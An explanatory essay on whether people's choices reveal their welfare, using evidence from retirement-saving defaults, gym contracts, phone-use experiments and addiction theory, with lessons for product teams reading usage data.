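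Sen tells a story about two boys who find a large apple and a small one. One boy invites the other to choose, and the other boy takes the large apple. When the first boy complains that he would have taken the small one, his friend asks why he is complaining, since he got the small one. Much as the first boy would have chosen the small apple out of politeness, a woman might watch all her sister's dull cooking videos out of loyalty, not because she enjoys them. The app will probably recommend more videos like them.

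Choices can also depend on what else is available. In *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993), Sen describes a dinner guest who leaves the last apple in the bowl out of politeness, but would take an apple if there were two. He also imagines someone who would rather have tea with an acquaintance than go home, but who goes home if the acquaintance offers a choice of tea or cocaine.

The second person breaks the weak axiom, since he chose tea over going home, but went home when he was offered cocaine as well as tea. He isn't confused, though, because he learned something about his host from the offer of cocaine.

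An economist can reply that the options have changed. Taking the last apple is different from taking one of two, and tea with a cocaine user is different from tea with somebody respectable. This is a fair reply, but to make it the economist needs to know about manners and drugs as well as choices. And if she can redescribe the options whenever two choices conflict, no behaviour will count as inconsistent.

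Likewise, if the recipe app starts showing adverts for miracle cures and people stop cooking its soups, they may like soup as much as ever but no longer trust the app.

The philosopher Daniel Hausman argues that choices reveal preferences only to someone who knows what the chooser believes. Someone who didn't know that Bernheim's woman expected bananas in the yellow box would conclude that she preferred pears to apples. Spring Gombe, a campaigner for access to medicines, repeats a Ugandan nurse's story about an eight-year-old boy who jumped out of a school window when staff came to take him for sleeping-sickness treatment. It would be absurd to conclude that he preferred to die of the disease.

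People's choices depend on both their beliefs and their preferences, so many combinations of the two can explain the same choice. Suppose an adult refuses a treatment that kills 5 per cent of patients. If she knows this and knows that the disease is nearly always fatal, she may dread the treatment more than she wants to live. But if she thinks the treatment kills half of those who take it and that the disease usually passes, she may be refusing because she wants to live.

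A product team can sometimes separate the two by experiment. If users keep choosing one pasta recipe over another, the team can show a random half of them how long each recipe takes. If those users switch, their earlier choices probably reflected a mistaken belief about the cooking time.

### Choice as a definition and choice as evidence

In *The Case for Mindless Economics*, Gul and Pesendorfer (2005) give the best-known defence of relying on choices alone. They argue that economics and psychology address different questions. On their view, a brain scan can't refute a utility function, because economists use it to summarise and predict choices and make no claim about what happens in the chooser's head. A post on Econlib (2006) accepts the logic, since a study of cats can't disprove a theorem about prime numbers, but objects that Gul and Pesendorfer come close to winning the argument by definition.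 *How mindless is standard economics really?* argues, against their account of the subject, that standard economics already uses evidence besides choices, because its theories have content that no choice could reveal.

Gul and Pesendorfer also define welfare by choice. Hausman (2012), in *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare*, quotes their rule that one policy is better for a person than another if and only if she would choose it, "given the opportunity". By this rule, a patient who would choose eflornithine over melarsoprol is better off with eflornithine even if she can't pay for either, whereas market demand leaves out her preference. But the rule provides no way to weigh her gain against a customer's. It does offer some protection against experts who think they know what is good for other people, which is useful because product developers often guess wrong.

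The drawback is that if "better for her" just means "what she would choose", a company that says its users are better off because they chose its product is saying only that they chose it. People who make this claim usually mean something more, and they need evidence for it.

Hausman rejects the definition even when a person's preferences are rational and well informed. He and McPherson give two reasons why welfare can't simply be the satisfaction of preferences. People want some things for other people's sake, and false beliefs can lead them to want what is worse for them. Hausman and McPherson still treat preferences as good but fallible evidence of welfare, and don't conclude that economists should ignore them.

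The strength of that evidence depends on how often people choose things that do them no good. Suppose a company builds 300 features, 100 of which would make users better off, and 80 of those 100 become popular. If 120 of the other 200 also become popular, a popular feature has only a 40 per cent chance of being good for users (80 out of 200). If only 20 of the others become popular, the chance is 80 per cent (80 out of 100). The company couldn't tell which case it was in just from seeing which features were popular.

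Sarch (2015), in *Hausman and McPherson on Welfare Economics and Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, replies to them that economists still need to show that people's self-interested preferences are reliable enough evidence of their welfare, or at least the best available. Whether they are probably varies a good deal between products, and it is harder to tell when a product changes what its users want or when one person's use affects others. To find out, a company would need some evidence of its users' welfare other than their use of the product, and much of the appeal of following behaviour was that it avoided the need for such evidence.

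## Retirement savings defaults and choices that depend on presentation

A company that uses people's choices as a guide to what to build has to decide which choices to follow, because people often choose differently when the same options are presented differently. The best-known example is retirement saving among American employees.

Many employers in the United States offer a 401(k) plan, a retirement account that workers pay into from their wages. The employer often adds money too, such as 50 cents for every dollar the worker saves. Under the traditional opt-in rule, a new employee joins the plan only if she asks to, while automatic enrolment includes her unless she asks to leave. The two rules differ only in the default, which is what happens if she does nothing. Economists use the term "frame" for a feature like this, which changes what people choose without changing their options.

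In *The Power of Suggestion*, Madrian and Shea (2001) studied a large health-care and insurance company that switched to automatic enrolment in its retirement plan in April 1998. By default, employees contributed 3 per cent of their pay to a low-risk money market fund. About 86 per cent of employees hired after the switch took part in the plan, compared with about 37 per cent of those hired in the year before it, after a similar time in the job.

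Many of the new participants also kept both the 3 per cent rate and the default fund, a combination that few earlier employees had picked. *Optimal Defaults and Active Decisions* (Carroll, Choi and colleagues, 2009) puts the share who initially kept both at about three-quarters across the early studies. If automatic enrolment had only made joining easier for people who already knew what they wanted, they would presumably have chosen a range of rates and funds, as earlier participants had. Madrian and Shea suggest that employees kept the defaults partly out of inertia and partly because they took them as advice.

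If the two groups of employees were alike, at least 49 in every 100 would be in the plan under automatic enrolment but out of it under the opt-in rule. If behaviour reveals preference, each of those 49 prefers joining to staying out and also prefers staying out to joining, which violates Samuelson's weak axiom. No employee started under both rules, so we can infer these contradictions from the group totals but cannot observe them in any individual.

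Blumenstock, Callen and Ghani (2018), in *Why Do Defaults Affect Behavior?*, randomly assigned employees in Afghanistan to different versions of a savings account, so unseen differences between the groups are unlikely to explain the results. Default enrolment raised participation by 40 percentage points, as much as if the employer had added 50 per cent to whatever people saved. They attribute the effect largely to present bias, the tendency to give extra weight to the present, and to the mental effort of thinking through different savings plans.

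### Making employees choose

An employer can also require employees to choose. Carroll and colleagues studied a large financial services company that did this until November 1997. It gave each new employee a form and 30 days to say whether they wanted to join its 401(k) plan. Anyone who ignored the form stayed out, but the company didn't publicise this, and only about 5 per cent failed to return it. The company then replaced the form with a phone number that employees could ring whenever they wanted to join. It made the change for convenience and didn't expect it to affect saving.

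After three months, 69 per cent of employees who received the form were in the plan, compared with 41 per cent of those who received the phone number. The gap shrank to 17 percentage points after two years and to 5 after three and a half years. Employees who received the phone number took 30 months to reach the participation rate that those who received the form reached in three months.

The company changed other features of the plan at the same time. For example, it added loans and more investment funds, but these should have made the plan more attractive to the later group. Employees who said no on the form also expected to wait until January for another chance. This may have hurried some of them into saying yes, but it can't explain a gap that was still there two years later.

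A manager who counted members after three months under the phone system would have concluded that 41 per cent of employees wanted the plan, but many of the others were apparently putting off the decision.

A compulsory question also frames the choice, so the answers on the form are not necessarily the employees' real preferences. The form came in a packet with others that the law required, so some people may have felt that a responsible new employee ought to say yes. Carroll and colleagues also point out that requiring an answer makes people struggle with a decision they may not be qualified to make, perhaps at a bad time, when some would have been glad for someone else to decide.

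In their mathematical model, a compulsory choice works better than a default when people are prone to procrastinate and the best savings rate varies a lot from person to person. For example, a young single parent who is short of cash and an older worker with little saved should not both be saving 3 per cent. A default is better when most people need the same savings rate, or when they know too little about finance to choose well. The researchers judged what was good for employees by the employees' preferences with present bias removed, and the decision to remove it could not come from the employees' choices alone.

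### Smaller effects over a working life

Automatic enrolment affects participation in retirement plans much more than it affects how much people end up with. *Default Options and Retirement Saving Dynamics* (Choukhmane 2025) uses data from more than 100 American plans and a British survey that followed the same people over time. After 12 months, automatic enrolment had the familiar large effects on participation and contributions, but by 36 months the average increase in saving was modest. Employees who hadn't been saving started to, and those who had been enrolled automatically saved less later. Choukhmane's model of lifetime saving predicts almost no long-term effect on wealth, except among the lowest earners.

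In *Smaller than We Thought?*, Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2024) reached a similar conclusion by studying nine companies that, between 2005 and 2011, began enrolling employees automatically, raising their contributions automatically over time, or both. The researchers compared 62,430 employees who joined in the year after the change with 55,937 who joined in the year before. Extrapolating from the first year on the job, as early studies did, would suggest that the policies raised saving by an average of 2.6 per cent of income, but the full calculation gave 0.6 per cent.

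People who had to opt in gradually caught up. Many employees refused the automatic increases, and in a larger set of 21 plans only 43 per cent accepted the first one. Others changed jobs before they had the right to keep their employer's contributions. People who left a company took 42 per cent of the money in their accounts as cash. Nine companies is a small sample, and the calculation assumes that people who leave will behave the same way under the same kind of plan in their next job. Even so, someone who judged automatic enrolment by its first-year effect would badly overestimate how much it changed retirement saving.

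The long-run evidence also bears on what employees reveal by doing nothing. Choukhmane can account for their inertia by assuming that it costs about $250 in trouble to change one's enrolment, where earlier studies had needed thousands of dollars. With such a cost, the 49 employees needn't be inconsistent. Let *v* be the value to an employee of being in the plan now, in dollars, which can be negative if she would rather have the cash. She stays out under the opt-in rule if *v* is less than 250, and she stays in under automatic enrolment if *v* is more than −250. Someone who follows the default both times therefore reveals only that

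−250 < *v* < 250.

She may care a lot about her retirement and still be in this range, because she can save more next year.

This explains well why a small obstacle can have a large effect on participation. But for a worker earning $20 an hour, $250 is more than a day's pay, which is a lot for one form. The figure probably includes dread, distraction and procrastination as well as time, and it is still an open question whether to respect those as part of what she wants.

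### A rule for conflicting choices

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, propose a way to judge welfare when a person's choices conflict, without trying to work out what she really wants. They start by separating the options from the frame, based on what would still matter if someone else chose for her. Someone choosing between a red car and a green one on her behalf could usefully ask which she would pick, because the colour means the same whoever chooses, so colour is part of the option. Which box on a form is already ticked matters only to the person filling it in, so it belongs to the frame.

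An economist could try to remove the conflict by treating enrollment by default and enrollment by request as different options, as with Sen's apples. But if she redescribed every choice this way, people's choices would offer little guidance.

Bernheim and Rangel's rule is that one option counts as better than another only if the person never chooses the other when both are available, in any frame that the analyst admits as evidence. In symbols, if *C*(*X*, *d*) is what she chooses from the set of options *X* in frame *d*, then

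*x* is better than *y* if *y* is not in *C*(*X*, *d*) for any admissible *X* and *d* where *X* contains both.

Suppose an employee can stay out of the plan or contribute 3, 6 or 15 per cent of her pay, and would choose as follows.

| Frame | Her choice |
|---|---|
| Opt-in | stay out |
| Automatic enrolment at 3 per cent | 3 per cent |
| Compulsory form | 6 per cent |

If all three frames count, the rule can't rank staying out, 3 per cent and 6 per cent against one another, since she chooses each of them in some frame while the others are available. It ranks all three above 15 per cent, which she never chooses. An employer could conclude that a default of 15 per cent would be bad for her, but couldn't tell which of the lower rates is best.

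If we exclude the opt-in frame, perhaps because the company never told her about the plan and she didn't know she had a choice, staying out ranks below both 3 and 6 per cent, because she chooses it in neither remaining frame. If we also exclude automatic enrolment, on the ground that she mistook the default for advice, 6 per cent ranks above everything else. But somebody who excluded automatic enrolment and the compulsory form instead, calling both undue pressure, would conclude from the same three choices that she is best off outside the plan.

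We can also apply the rule to Madrian and Shea's company if we assume that nobody there would join under opt-in but leave under automatic enrolment. Joining is then better for the 37 per cent who would be in the plan under either rule, and staying out is better for the 14 per cent who would be out under either. For the remaining 49 per cent, whose participation depends on the default, the rule does not determine which is better.

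Bernheim and Rangel accept this. They prove that their rule never ranks options in a circle, and that any rule making finer distinctions will sometimes overrule a choice the person made in an admissible frame. They also let analysts exclude frames that confuse or manipulate people, as long as the analysts give their reasons openly. Sometimes there are good reasons on both sides, and economists can't settle the disagreement from the choices alone. If someone chooses one thing in advance and another when the time comes, one economist may trust the earlier choice because it was free from temptation, while another may trust the later one because only then could the person properly appreciate the reward.

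Bernheim, Fradkin and Popov (2015), in *The Welfare Economics of Default Options in 401(k) Plans*, found that the best default contribution rate depends on why people stick to defaults and on which choices count as evidence of their preferences. They found fairly robust arguments both for setting it at the highest rate the employer will match and for setting it at zero.

### Correcting choices for error

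Many behavioural economists treat some choices as mistakes and try to work out what the person would have chosen without the mistake. Beshears and his co-authors use this approach to find what they call a person's normative preferences. In *Nudge* (2008), the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein say they want to make people better off "as judged by themselves", by which they mean roughly what people would decide with full attention, complete information, unlimited mental ability and perfect self-control. Hausman, who defends a version of this approach, calls it preference purification.

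Thaler and Sunstein's best-known example is a cafeteria whose customers tend to take whatever food is most prominent. If their choices depend on how the director lays out the counter, there is no choice independent of the layout for her to follow. She has to put something at the front, so Thaler and Sunstein think she should arrange the food the way she believes will leave her customers best off.

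Later regret gives some reason to correct people's retirement saving choices, but it may not show that they chose wrongly. Ludwig, Mullainathan and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithms as A Vehicle to Reflective Equilibrium*, cite a survey in which more than half of Americans aged 60 to 79 wished they had saved more earlier in life. By that age, people have already enjoyed whatever they spent the money on, and they can wish they had saved more without giving any of it up. Ludwig and colleagues also point out that employees have to fund their pension contributions somehow. An employee who does so by visiting ageing parents less or borrowing on a high-interest credit card may be worse off, and someone about to be evicted should probably be saving less.

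Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, raise a deeper objection. They agree that some choices are plainly mistakes. For instance, energy suppliers sell identical electricity at different prices, and customers facing complicated tariffs often fail to buy from the cheapest. They would presumably rather have paid less. But here price ranks the tariffs independently of anyone's taste, and most choices that depend on presentation have no comparable ranking.

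One of their examples is an experiment by Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Thaler. Some students chose between a coffee mug and various sums of money. Others received the mug first and then said at which prices they would sell it. Both groups could go home with either the mug or the money, yet the median value was $3.12 among those choosing and $7.12 among those selling. Being told you own a mug is a poor reason to value it more than twice as highly, but the experiment doesn't show whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low.

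In another experiment, workers chose a free snack to be delivered a week later. They were more likely to pick something unhealthy if they chose late in the afternoon, when most of them were presumably hungrier, even when the delivery time was the same. Being hungry today is a bad reason to want a Mars bar next week, but that doesn't mean they really wanted an apple. Even a person with unlimited mental ability would still have to decide which she preferred.

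Infante and colleagues conclude that preference purification assumes that each person contains a rational agent with consistent preferences, trapped in a psychological shell that distorts its actions. Economists who rely on this agent don't give a psychological explanation of how it forms its preferences. Asking people how happy they are doesn't avoid the difficulty, because their answers also depend on what they happen to be thinking about.

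Thoma (2020), reviewing the book in which Sugden develops the argument, calls the critique powerful. Hausman disputed it. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden replied to him in *‘On the Econ within’* (2016), acknowledging that he doesn't fully endorse the approach they were criticising. *The Econ within or the Econ above* defends purification by separating procedural rationality, which concerns how a person reasons, from structural rationality, which concerns whether her attitudes fit together. An economist who uses only the structural idea can ask what a person's preferences would be if they were consistent, without assuming that an inner self already holds those consistent preferences.

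This is a good answer to the objection about an inner agent. It helps less with choosing a default, because there are usually several ways to make preferences consistent. A student who would value the mug at $3 when choosing and $7 when selling could settle on any value from $3 to $7.

Bernheim avoids the problem by defining welfare by choice, as Gul and Pesendorfer do. On this approach, the student is better off with the mug than with $2 and better off with $8 than with the mug, but the mug isn't ranked against amounts between $3 and $7. This seems the most believable description of many preferences. An employee who thinks carefully may conclude that she doesn't want to save 15 per cent of her pay, or to go without her employer's contribution, and still have no view on whether 5 or 6 per cent is better. She then has a reflective preference, but it's a range, and a default can still move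 her within it.

### Valuing opportunity

Sugden proposes that economists stop asking which choices reveal what is good for people. In the review *Robert Sugden’s The Community of Advantage*, Collins describes Sugden's 2018 book as an attempt to replace the utilitarian basis of economics with a contractarian one, which looks for arrangements that each person could agree to as being in her own interest. Sugden argues that everyone has an interest in having more opportunities to get what she might want, even if what she wants changes with how the options are presented. Someone who would take the mug today and the money tomorrow benefits from being able to do either, and no economist has to decide which is her true preference.

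Sugden's standard of judging policies by the opportunities they offer guards against overconfident experts, but it gives little help in choosing a default. Opt-in and automatic enrolment offer an employee the same opportunities, so neither is better by this standard, although they produce very different participation rates. Sugden could reply that this is the right result for people who have no settled preference. That reply is less convincing for someone who wanted to join but never got round to enrolling.

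People can also pass up an option they would otherwise choose because there are too many others. Bernheim and Rangel describe a shopper who picks strawberry jam whenever there is only one other flavour but buys nothing when there are thirty in total.

Still, opportunity is a useful standard for judging how hard a default is to leave. An app that lets people turn off its emails with one click gives them a better opportunity to do so than one that hides the setting four menus deep. The first app's data are also better evidence of what its users want, since people who don't want the emails have less reason to put up with them.

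### Usage data and the default behind them

An app has to open on some screen, show some item first and give each setting an initial value, so usage data always record choices made under a particular presentation. Carroll and colleagues mention that defaults strongly affect even whether people consent to marketing emails. If a team ticks the consent box in advance and then reports that most of its users want the emails, its figure reflects the default as well as the users' preferences.

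Collecting more data doesn't help, any more than it did with autoplay. Ludwig and colleagues compare what a person chooses, *D*, with what she would choose on reflection, *D*\*. Her error is

*ε* = *D* − *D*\*.

Following revealed preference means assuming that the error *ε* is about zero for everyone, while nudging means assuming that most people err in the same direction. A recommender system that learns from past choices relies on *ε* averaging out to zero among similar people in similar situations. A default can make that last assumption false, and the system may then mistake the default for people's taste and recommend it back to them.

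An A/B test of the default is more informative, though it doesn't show which version is right. Suppose the recipe app offers a weekly email, and 80 per cent of new users subscribe when the box is already ticked, compared with 25 per cent when it is unticked. If nobody reacts against the default, about 25 per cent want the email under either design and 20 per cent don't want it under either. The other 55 per cent follow the default. They account for the ticked box's entire 55-point lead, so the team would be wrong to treat that lead as a reason to launch it.

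The team could then ask a random sample of new users to say yes or no before they continue. It can't do this for every setting, because people would give up before they reached a recipe. Following Carroll and colleagues' model, it should ask only about important settings on which users' preferences differ, and set a default for the rest.

As another check, Ludwig and colleagues suggest giving a small random sample of people more information and suggestions and seeing whether they change their minds. The closer people already are to what they would choose on reflection, the less they should change. The recipe team could wait a month, tell some users how many of the emails they had opened, and ask whether they wanted to keep getting them. If users who started with a ticked box and users who started with an unticked one now gave similar answers, they would probably have a preference that the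 default had obscured. If the answers still depended on the starting point, the team would have to choose a default but couldn't learn the right one from its users, because their behaviour would seem to confirm whichever it picked.

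## Phone use and the problem of self-control

Defaults change people's choices by changing how the options are presented. Choices can also change when the presentation stays the same, because the time to act has arrived. The man who planned on Monday to cook on Thursday, then watched cake videos until midnight instead, was deciding about the same evening both times. The usual explanation is present bias, the extra weight people give to the immediate moment. Blumenstock and his co-authors also attributed much of the effect of defaults to present bias.

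Gruber and Köszegi, in *Is Addiction “Rational”?*, describe this with a formula from the economist David Laibson. On day *t*, a person values a course of action at

*U*<sub>t</sub> + *β*(*δU*<sub>t+1</sub> + *δ*²*U*<sub>t+2</sub> + …),

where each *U* is the utility of one day. The factor *δ* measures ordinary patience, and shrinks a benefit or cost further with each day of delay. The factor *β* shrinks everything that isn't happening today, by the same proportion however far off it is. Someone with a *β* of 1 has no present bias.

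Suppose an hour of scrolling in bed gives a woman 6 units of pleasure now and takes away 8 tomorrow, when she is tired. Her *β* is 0.7 and her *δ* is 1. Tonight the hour is worth 6 − 0.7 × 8 = 0.4, so she scrolls. If she had decided a week ago, both the pleasure and the tiredness would have been in the future. The hour would then have been worth 0.7 × 6 − 0.7 × 8 = −1.4, so she would have chosen to sleep.

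Impatience alone doesn't produce this reversal. With a *β* of 1 and a *δ* of 0.7 per day, she still scrolls tonight for the same 0.4. But the value of the hour a week ahead is also slightly positive (0.7⁷ × 0.4 ≈ 0.03), so she plans to scroll and then does. An app's logs would show the same hour of use for both versions of her.

With *δ* at 1, a present-biased person reverses her plan only if the pleasure is less than the later cost but more than *β* times that cost, which here means between 5.6 and 8. She would choose a video worth 10 whether she decided in advance or in the moment, and one worth 3 wouldn't tempt her. So present bias casts doubt on only some of people's choices.

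Her behaviour also depends on whether she foresees the reversal. If she expects to scroll, economists call her sophisticated, and she may want a commitment device, which restricts her own later choices. A week ahead, an app that blocked the scrolling would be worth up to 1.4 to her. If she is naive, she expects to go to sleep as planned and sees no need for the app.

### Gym members who pay for visits they don't make

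Naivety can distort purchases as well as clicks. In *Paying Not to Go to the Gym*, DellaVigna and Malmendier followed 7,752 members of three New England health clubs over three years. Members who paid a flat fee of more than $70 a month went 4.3 times a month on average, paying over $17 a visit when they could have bought ten visits for $100. They could have saved about $600 each over their membership.

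The fee made sense given how often users expected to go. They predicted 9.5 visits a month, which at a fee of $80 would have cost about $8.40 a visit, but they made only 4.17. Someone who saw only the contracts would have concluded that monthly members exercised at least twice a week.

Retention, the share of customers who stay or come back after a given period, was misleading too. Members on the monthly contract paid extra for the right to leave at any time, yet they were 17 per cent more likely than members on the annual contract to stay enrolled beyond a year. The monthly contract renewed automatically until the member cancelled, while the annual one expired, so higher retention was not necessarily a sign that monthly members were happier. On average, 2.3 full months passed between a member's last visit and the end of the contract.

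A member who knows they have weak self-control might choose the flat fee on purpose, because it makes each visit free and so makes it easier to go. That would explain the overpayment, but not the wrong forecasts or the late cancellations. DellaVigna and Malmendier think overconfidence is the simplest explanation. Members may have overestimated their self-control, or how easy it would become to fit in exercise. Pressure from sales staff could explain most of the other findings, but not the forecasts.

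### Bonuses and limits on 2,000 phones

The most thorough test of present bias in phone use is an experiment reported in *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021). Between March and July 2020, about 2,000 American adults with Android phones installed an app that recorded their screen time. The researchers focused on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, which participants used for a combined average of 153 minutes a day.

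A random quarter of participants could earn a bonus for using these apps less during one three-week period. The bonus was $50 for each hour they cut from their daily average, up to $150, which works out at $2.50 for each hour not spent on the apps. They cut their use by 56 minutes a day, or 39 per cent compared with the control group. After the payments stopped, they still used the apps 19 minutes a day less over the next three weeks, and 12 minutes less over the three weeks after that.

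Separately, a randomly chosen 60 per cent of participants could set daily limits for each app on their phone. Nobody paid them to set limits, and a change to a limit took effect only the next day. At some point 89 per cent set a limit low enough to restrict their usual use, and 78 per cent still had one in the last weeks of the study. Access to the limits reduced use of the six apps by 22 minutes a day, or 16 per cent, over twelve weeks. About half of that time went to other apps on the same phone, so total phone use fell by less than 22 minutes a day.

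The two treatments separate habit from present bias. Once the bonus ends, people no longer lose money by scrolling, so if they still scroll less, it must be because they scrolled less before. That is evidence of habit, and it would appear even in people with perfect self-control. The limits test for present bias because they offer no reward. Someone who expects her phone use tomorrow to match what she wants it to be today has no reason to restrict herself, however strong her habits are.

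The researchers also asked the control group to predict their own use, after reminding them how much they had used the apps recently and offering a small reward for accuracy. People were slightly naive, underestimating their use over the next three weeks by 6.1 minutes a day, or about 4 per cent, and they kept making the same mistake in later surveys.

### The share of use that people would rather avoid

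Twenty-two minutes understates the problem if scrolling tonight also makes people want to scroll more next month. Allcott and colleagues model this with a stock of habit that past use builds up. A share *ρ* of the stock, including what the latest use has added, carries over from one three-week period to the next, and each unit of stock adds *λ* minutes to daily use. If self-control problems directly add *d* minutes a day, their long-run effect is

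*d* ÷ (1 − *λρ*/(1 − *ρ*)).

The two habit figures come from how the bonus's effect faded. Use was down by 56 minutes during the bonus and by 19 in the next period, so about 34 per cent of the change carried over, which gives *λρ*. The reduction then shrank to 12 minutes, which shows how quickly the stock fades. Together, these changes imply a *ρ* of about 0.30 and a *λ* of about 1.15. The limits cut use by 24.3 minutes a day in their first three weeks, so the long-run effect is 24.3 ÷ (1 − 0.49), or about 48 minutes a day. That is 31 per cent of the 153 minutes people spent on the apps.

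The 31 per cent estimate is less certain than the effects of the bonus and the limits. If habits fade as people use the apps less, the effect of the limits should have grown, but it shrank slightly. The researchers suggest that people may have lost some motivation to use the limits, or that habits may respond differently to limits than to prices. They also assume that the limits removed all temptation. Many people postponed their limits when they reached them, so the estimate is conservative. The participants were volunteers, and surveys guided them through setting limits that matched their stated ideals, so just adding the feature to a settings menu would probably have achieved less.

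The effect also varied widely between participants. Self-control problems added less than 10 minutes a day for about a quarter of them, but more than 100 minutes for 13 per cent. A team that adds up everyone's minutes therefore gives most weight to the people whose use is furthest from what they would have planned.

People can use an app too much and still value it highly, so it doesn't follow that these people would be better off without the apps. Allcott and colleagues put the loss from overuse at about $4.62 a person over three weeks, close to the $4.20 that people would give up on average to keep the limits for that long. Facebook users in the study by Brynjolfsson and his co-authors wanted about $31 to stay off Facebook for a month.

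People's judgements in hindsight weakly support their plans. Both treatments led them to report fewer signs of addiction, such as losing sleep or using the phone for longer than they intended. The bonus raised an index of well-being by 0.09 standard deviations, mostly because people could concentrate better. The limits raised it by 0.04, which could be due to chance. Neither treatment had a clear effect on happiness, anxiety or depression.

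### Heavy use as a consistent plan

Use can be heavy without present bias. Becker and Murphy (1988), in *A Theory of Rational Addiction*, call a good addictive for a person if consuming more of it now leads her to consume more later. By this definition, people can be addicted to work, music, jogging or religion as well as cigarettes. In their model, the addict knows how the good will affect her. She smokes if the pleasure outweighs the price of the cigarettes and the later harm to her health and earnings. Her heavy smoking is part of a plan she would have endorsed in advance.

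"A Theory of Rational Addiction" responds to the obvious objections to treating addiction as a rational choice. Addicts are often miserable, but Becker and Murphy argue that many took up the habit because of a divorce or some other misfortune, and would be even more miserable without it. They think people end strong addictions abruptly because a brief, severe loss is smaller overall than the loss from quitting gradually. They compare smokers who say they want to stop but can't to single people who say they want to marry but can't. In their view, these smokers will stop when they find a way of doing it whose long-term benefits sufficiently outweigh the short-term pain, and their failed attempts are experiments in finding one.

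If this theory is right about phones, a team can treat even habitual heavy use as good evidence that people value the product. The lasting effect of the bonus is consistent with the theory, which includes habit.

Becker and Murphy proposed a test of whether addicts look ahead. If the price of cigarettes is going to rise, a forward-looking smoker should cut down before it does, because smoking less now will make it easier to smoke less later. Gruber and Köszegi used birth records from American states that had passed a cigarette tax increase but not yet begun to charge it, and found that pregnant women were already smoking less. This is evidence against the view that smokers ignore the future. But a present-biased smoker who looks ahead would also cut down early, so the finding doesn't show that smokers' plans are consistent.

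Phone users did worse on this test. Participants knew about the bonus three weeks before it began, but the amount they cut their use beforehand was only 12 per cent of what the model predicts for fully forward-looking people. Yet they correctly predicted that the bonus would have a lasting effect. They seem to have understood the habit but not taken it into account when they used their phones.

Self-control devices are a better way to tell the theories apart. Gruber and Köszegi distinguish them from quitting aids, which make quitting less unpleasant. Anyone might want a quitting aid. A self-control device makes smoking less attractive. In one study, smokers tore up a dollar bill for every cigarette above their daily limit. A person with consistent plans has no use for this, because if she didn't want the extra cigarette, she wouldn't smoke it. She has no use for setting herself an app limit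 for the same reason.

It is also hard to explain why people's forecasts miss in the same direction if they plan consistently and foresee the results. Among American high-school seniors who smoked, 56 per cent said they wouldn't be smoking in five years, but only 31 per cent of that group had quit by then. The gym members' forecasts also erred toward their good intentions, and so did the phone users', though the phone users missed by much less.

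A defender of rational addiction could reply that participants set limits to please the researchers, or out of confusion. That is a real problem in studies that offer an unfamiliar contract once, but it is less convincing here because people kept their limits for weeks, and those who set tighter ones also tended to report more interest in cutting down. Present bias better explains a good part of phone use, but Becker and Murphy may well be right about the many people who didn't want to change anything. At the start, 42 per cent of participants said they used their phones the right amount.

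### Why so few people use blockers

If people wanted less screen time, one might expect them to buy tools that enforce it, or at least to use the free ones. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song's policy brief *Digital addiction* (2026) acknowledges that most major platforms and devices offer screen-time limits that people rarely use. Even in the experiment, about 42 per cent of participants with access to the limits wouldn't give up any money to keep them. Taken at face value, this behaviour reveals that most users are content with their screen time.

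But a person may not pay to prevent her own lapses if she is even slightly wrong about them. The woman who scrolls in bed has a *β* of 0.7. Suppose she knows she is present-biased but underestimates the bias by a quarter, roughly as much as the phone users underestimated temptation. She then believes her *β* is 0.775 and predicts that scrolling will be worth 6 − 0.775 × 8 = −0.2 when the time comes. She expects to resist, so she won't pay anything for a blocker, and then she scrolls.

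Purchases alone can't test this reply, because it takes buying a blocker as evidence that someone is present-biased and not buying one as evidence that she is present-biased and naive about it. A better test also compares her forecasts of her phone use with her actual use. If she predicts her use correctly and still turns down the blocker, naivety isn't the reason.

She may turn down a blocker because it would sometimes stop her from using her phone when she has good reason to. Suppose that one evening in five, a friend needs her and an hour on the phone is worth 20 instead of 6, with the same loss of 8 the next day. A strict blocker leaves her 2 better off on an ordinary evening but 12 worse off when her friend needs her. On average she loses 0.8 an evening (0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 12 = −0.8), so she should refuse it even if she foresees her lapses perfectly. Her refusal would not show that she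 is happy with how she spends the other four evenings.

The limits built into Apple and Android phones deal with this by letting people override them immediately, so they do little to stop someone who is tempted. A delay might work better. If the woman has to ask for more time several minutes before she gets it, both the pleasure and the tiredness are in the future when she asks. She will ask when her friend needs her, since 20 is more than 8, but not on an ordinary evening, since 6 is less than 8. This depends on temptation fading within those minutes.

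Allcott and colleagues built such delays into their experiment. When people reached a limit, some could extend it immediately, some had to wait 2, 5 or 20 minutes, and some couldn't extend it at all. With Peter Maxted and Carl Meyer, they are now using these differences to study how much friction a limit should have. Apps such as One Sec and ScreenZen already do something similar by making people pause before an app opens.

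Education may help people who don't foresee their lapses. The 2026 brief cites an experiment by Joshi, Kaur and Song in which a digital wellness programme reduced the signs of addiction that college students reported. It also warns that the 2020 results may be out of date, because short videos have become far more popular since then.

For builders, the brief usefully distinguishes features that people enjoy and would gladly allow themselves more of in future from features that they use in the moment but would switch off in advance. Both can increase the time people spend, so an A/B test that measures minutes can't tell them apart. The recipe team could instead ask a random half of its users each morning whether to autoplay videos that night, and ask the other half at 11 p.m. If many more people say yes at 11 p.m., at least some of autoplay's extra minutes probably come from present bias.

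## Paying people to leave Facebook and TikTok

Minutes of use are a poor measure of how much people value an app, since even people who overuse it may be glad to have it. Economists have tried to measure the value more directly by offering people money to stop. The smallest payment a person would take to give up a product is called her willingness to accept. When the product is free, this also estimates her consumer surplus, the value she gets from it beyond what she pays.

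Free apps look very good for their users when measured by how much people must be paid to give them up. In *Using massive online choice experiments to measure changes in well-being*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and Eggers (2019) asked a representative sample of American Facebook users to choose between keeping Facebook and giving it up for a month in return for a sum between $1 and $1,000. Each person answered one question about one sum, but the sums varied from person to person, so the researchers could draw a demand curve from the share who refused at each price.

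The researchers also told people that they would carry out the choice of one respondent in every 200. If that person had agreed to leave, she got the money at the end of the month, after the researchers had verified that she had stayed off Facebook. This gave people a reason to answer honestly, because someone who would happily leave for $40 could only lose by turning down $50.

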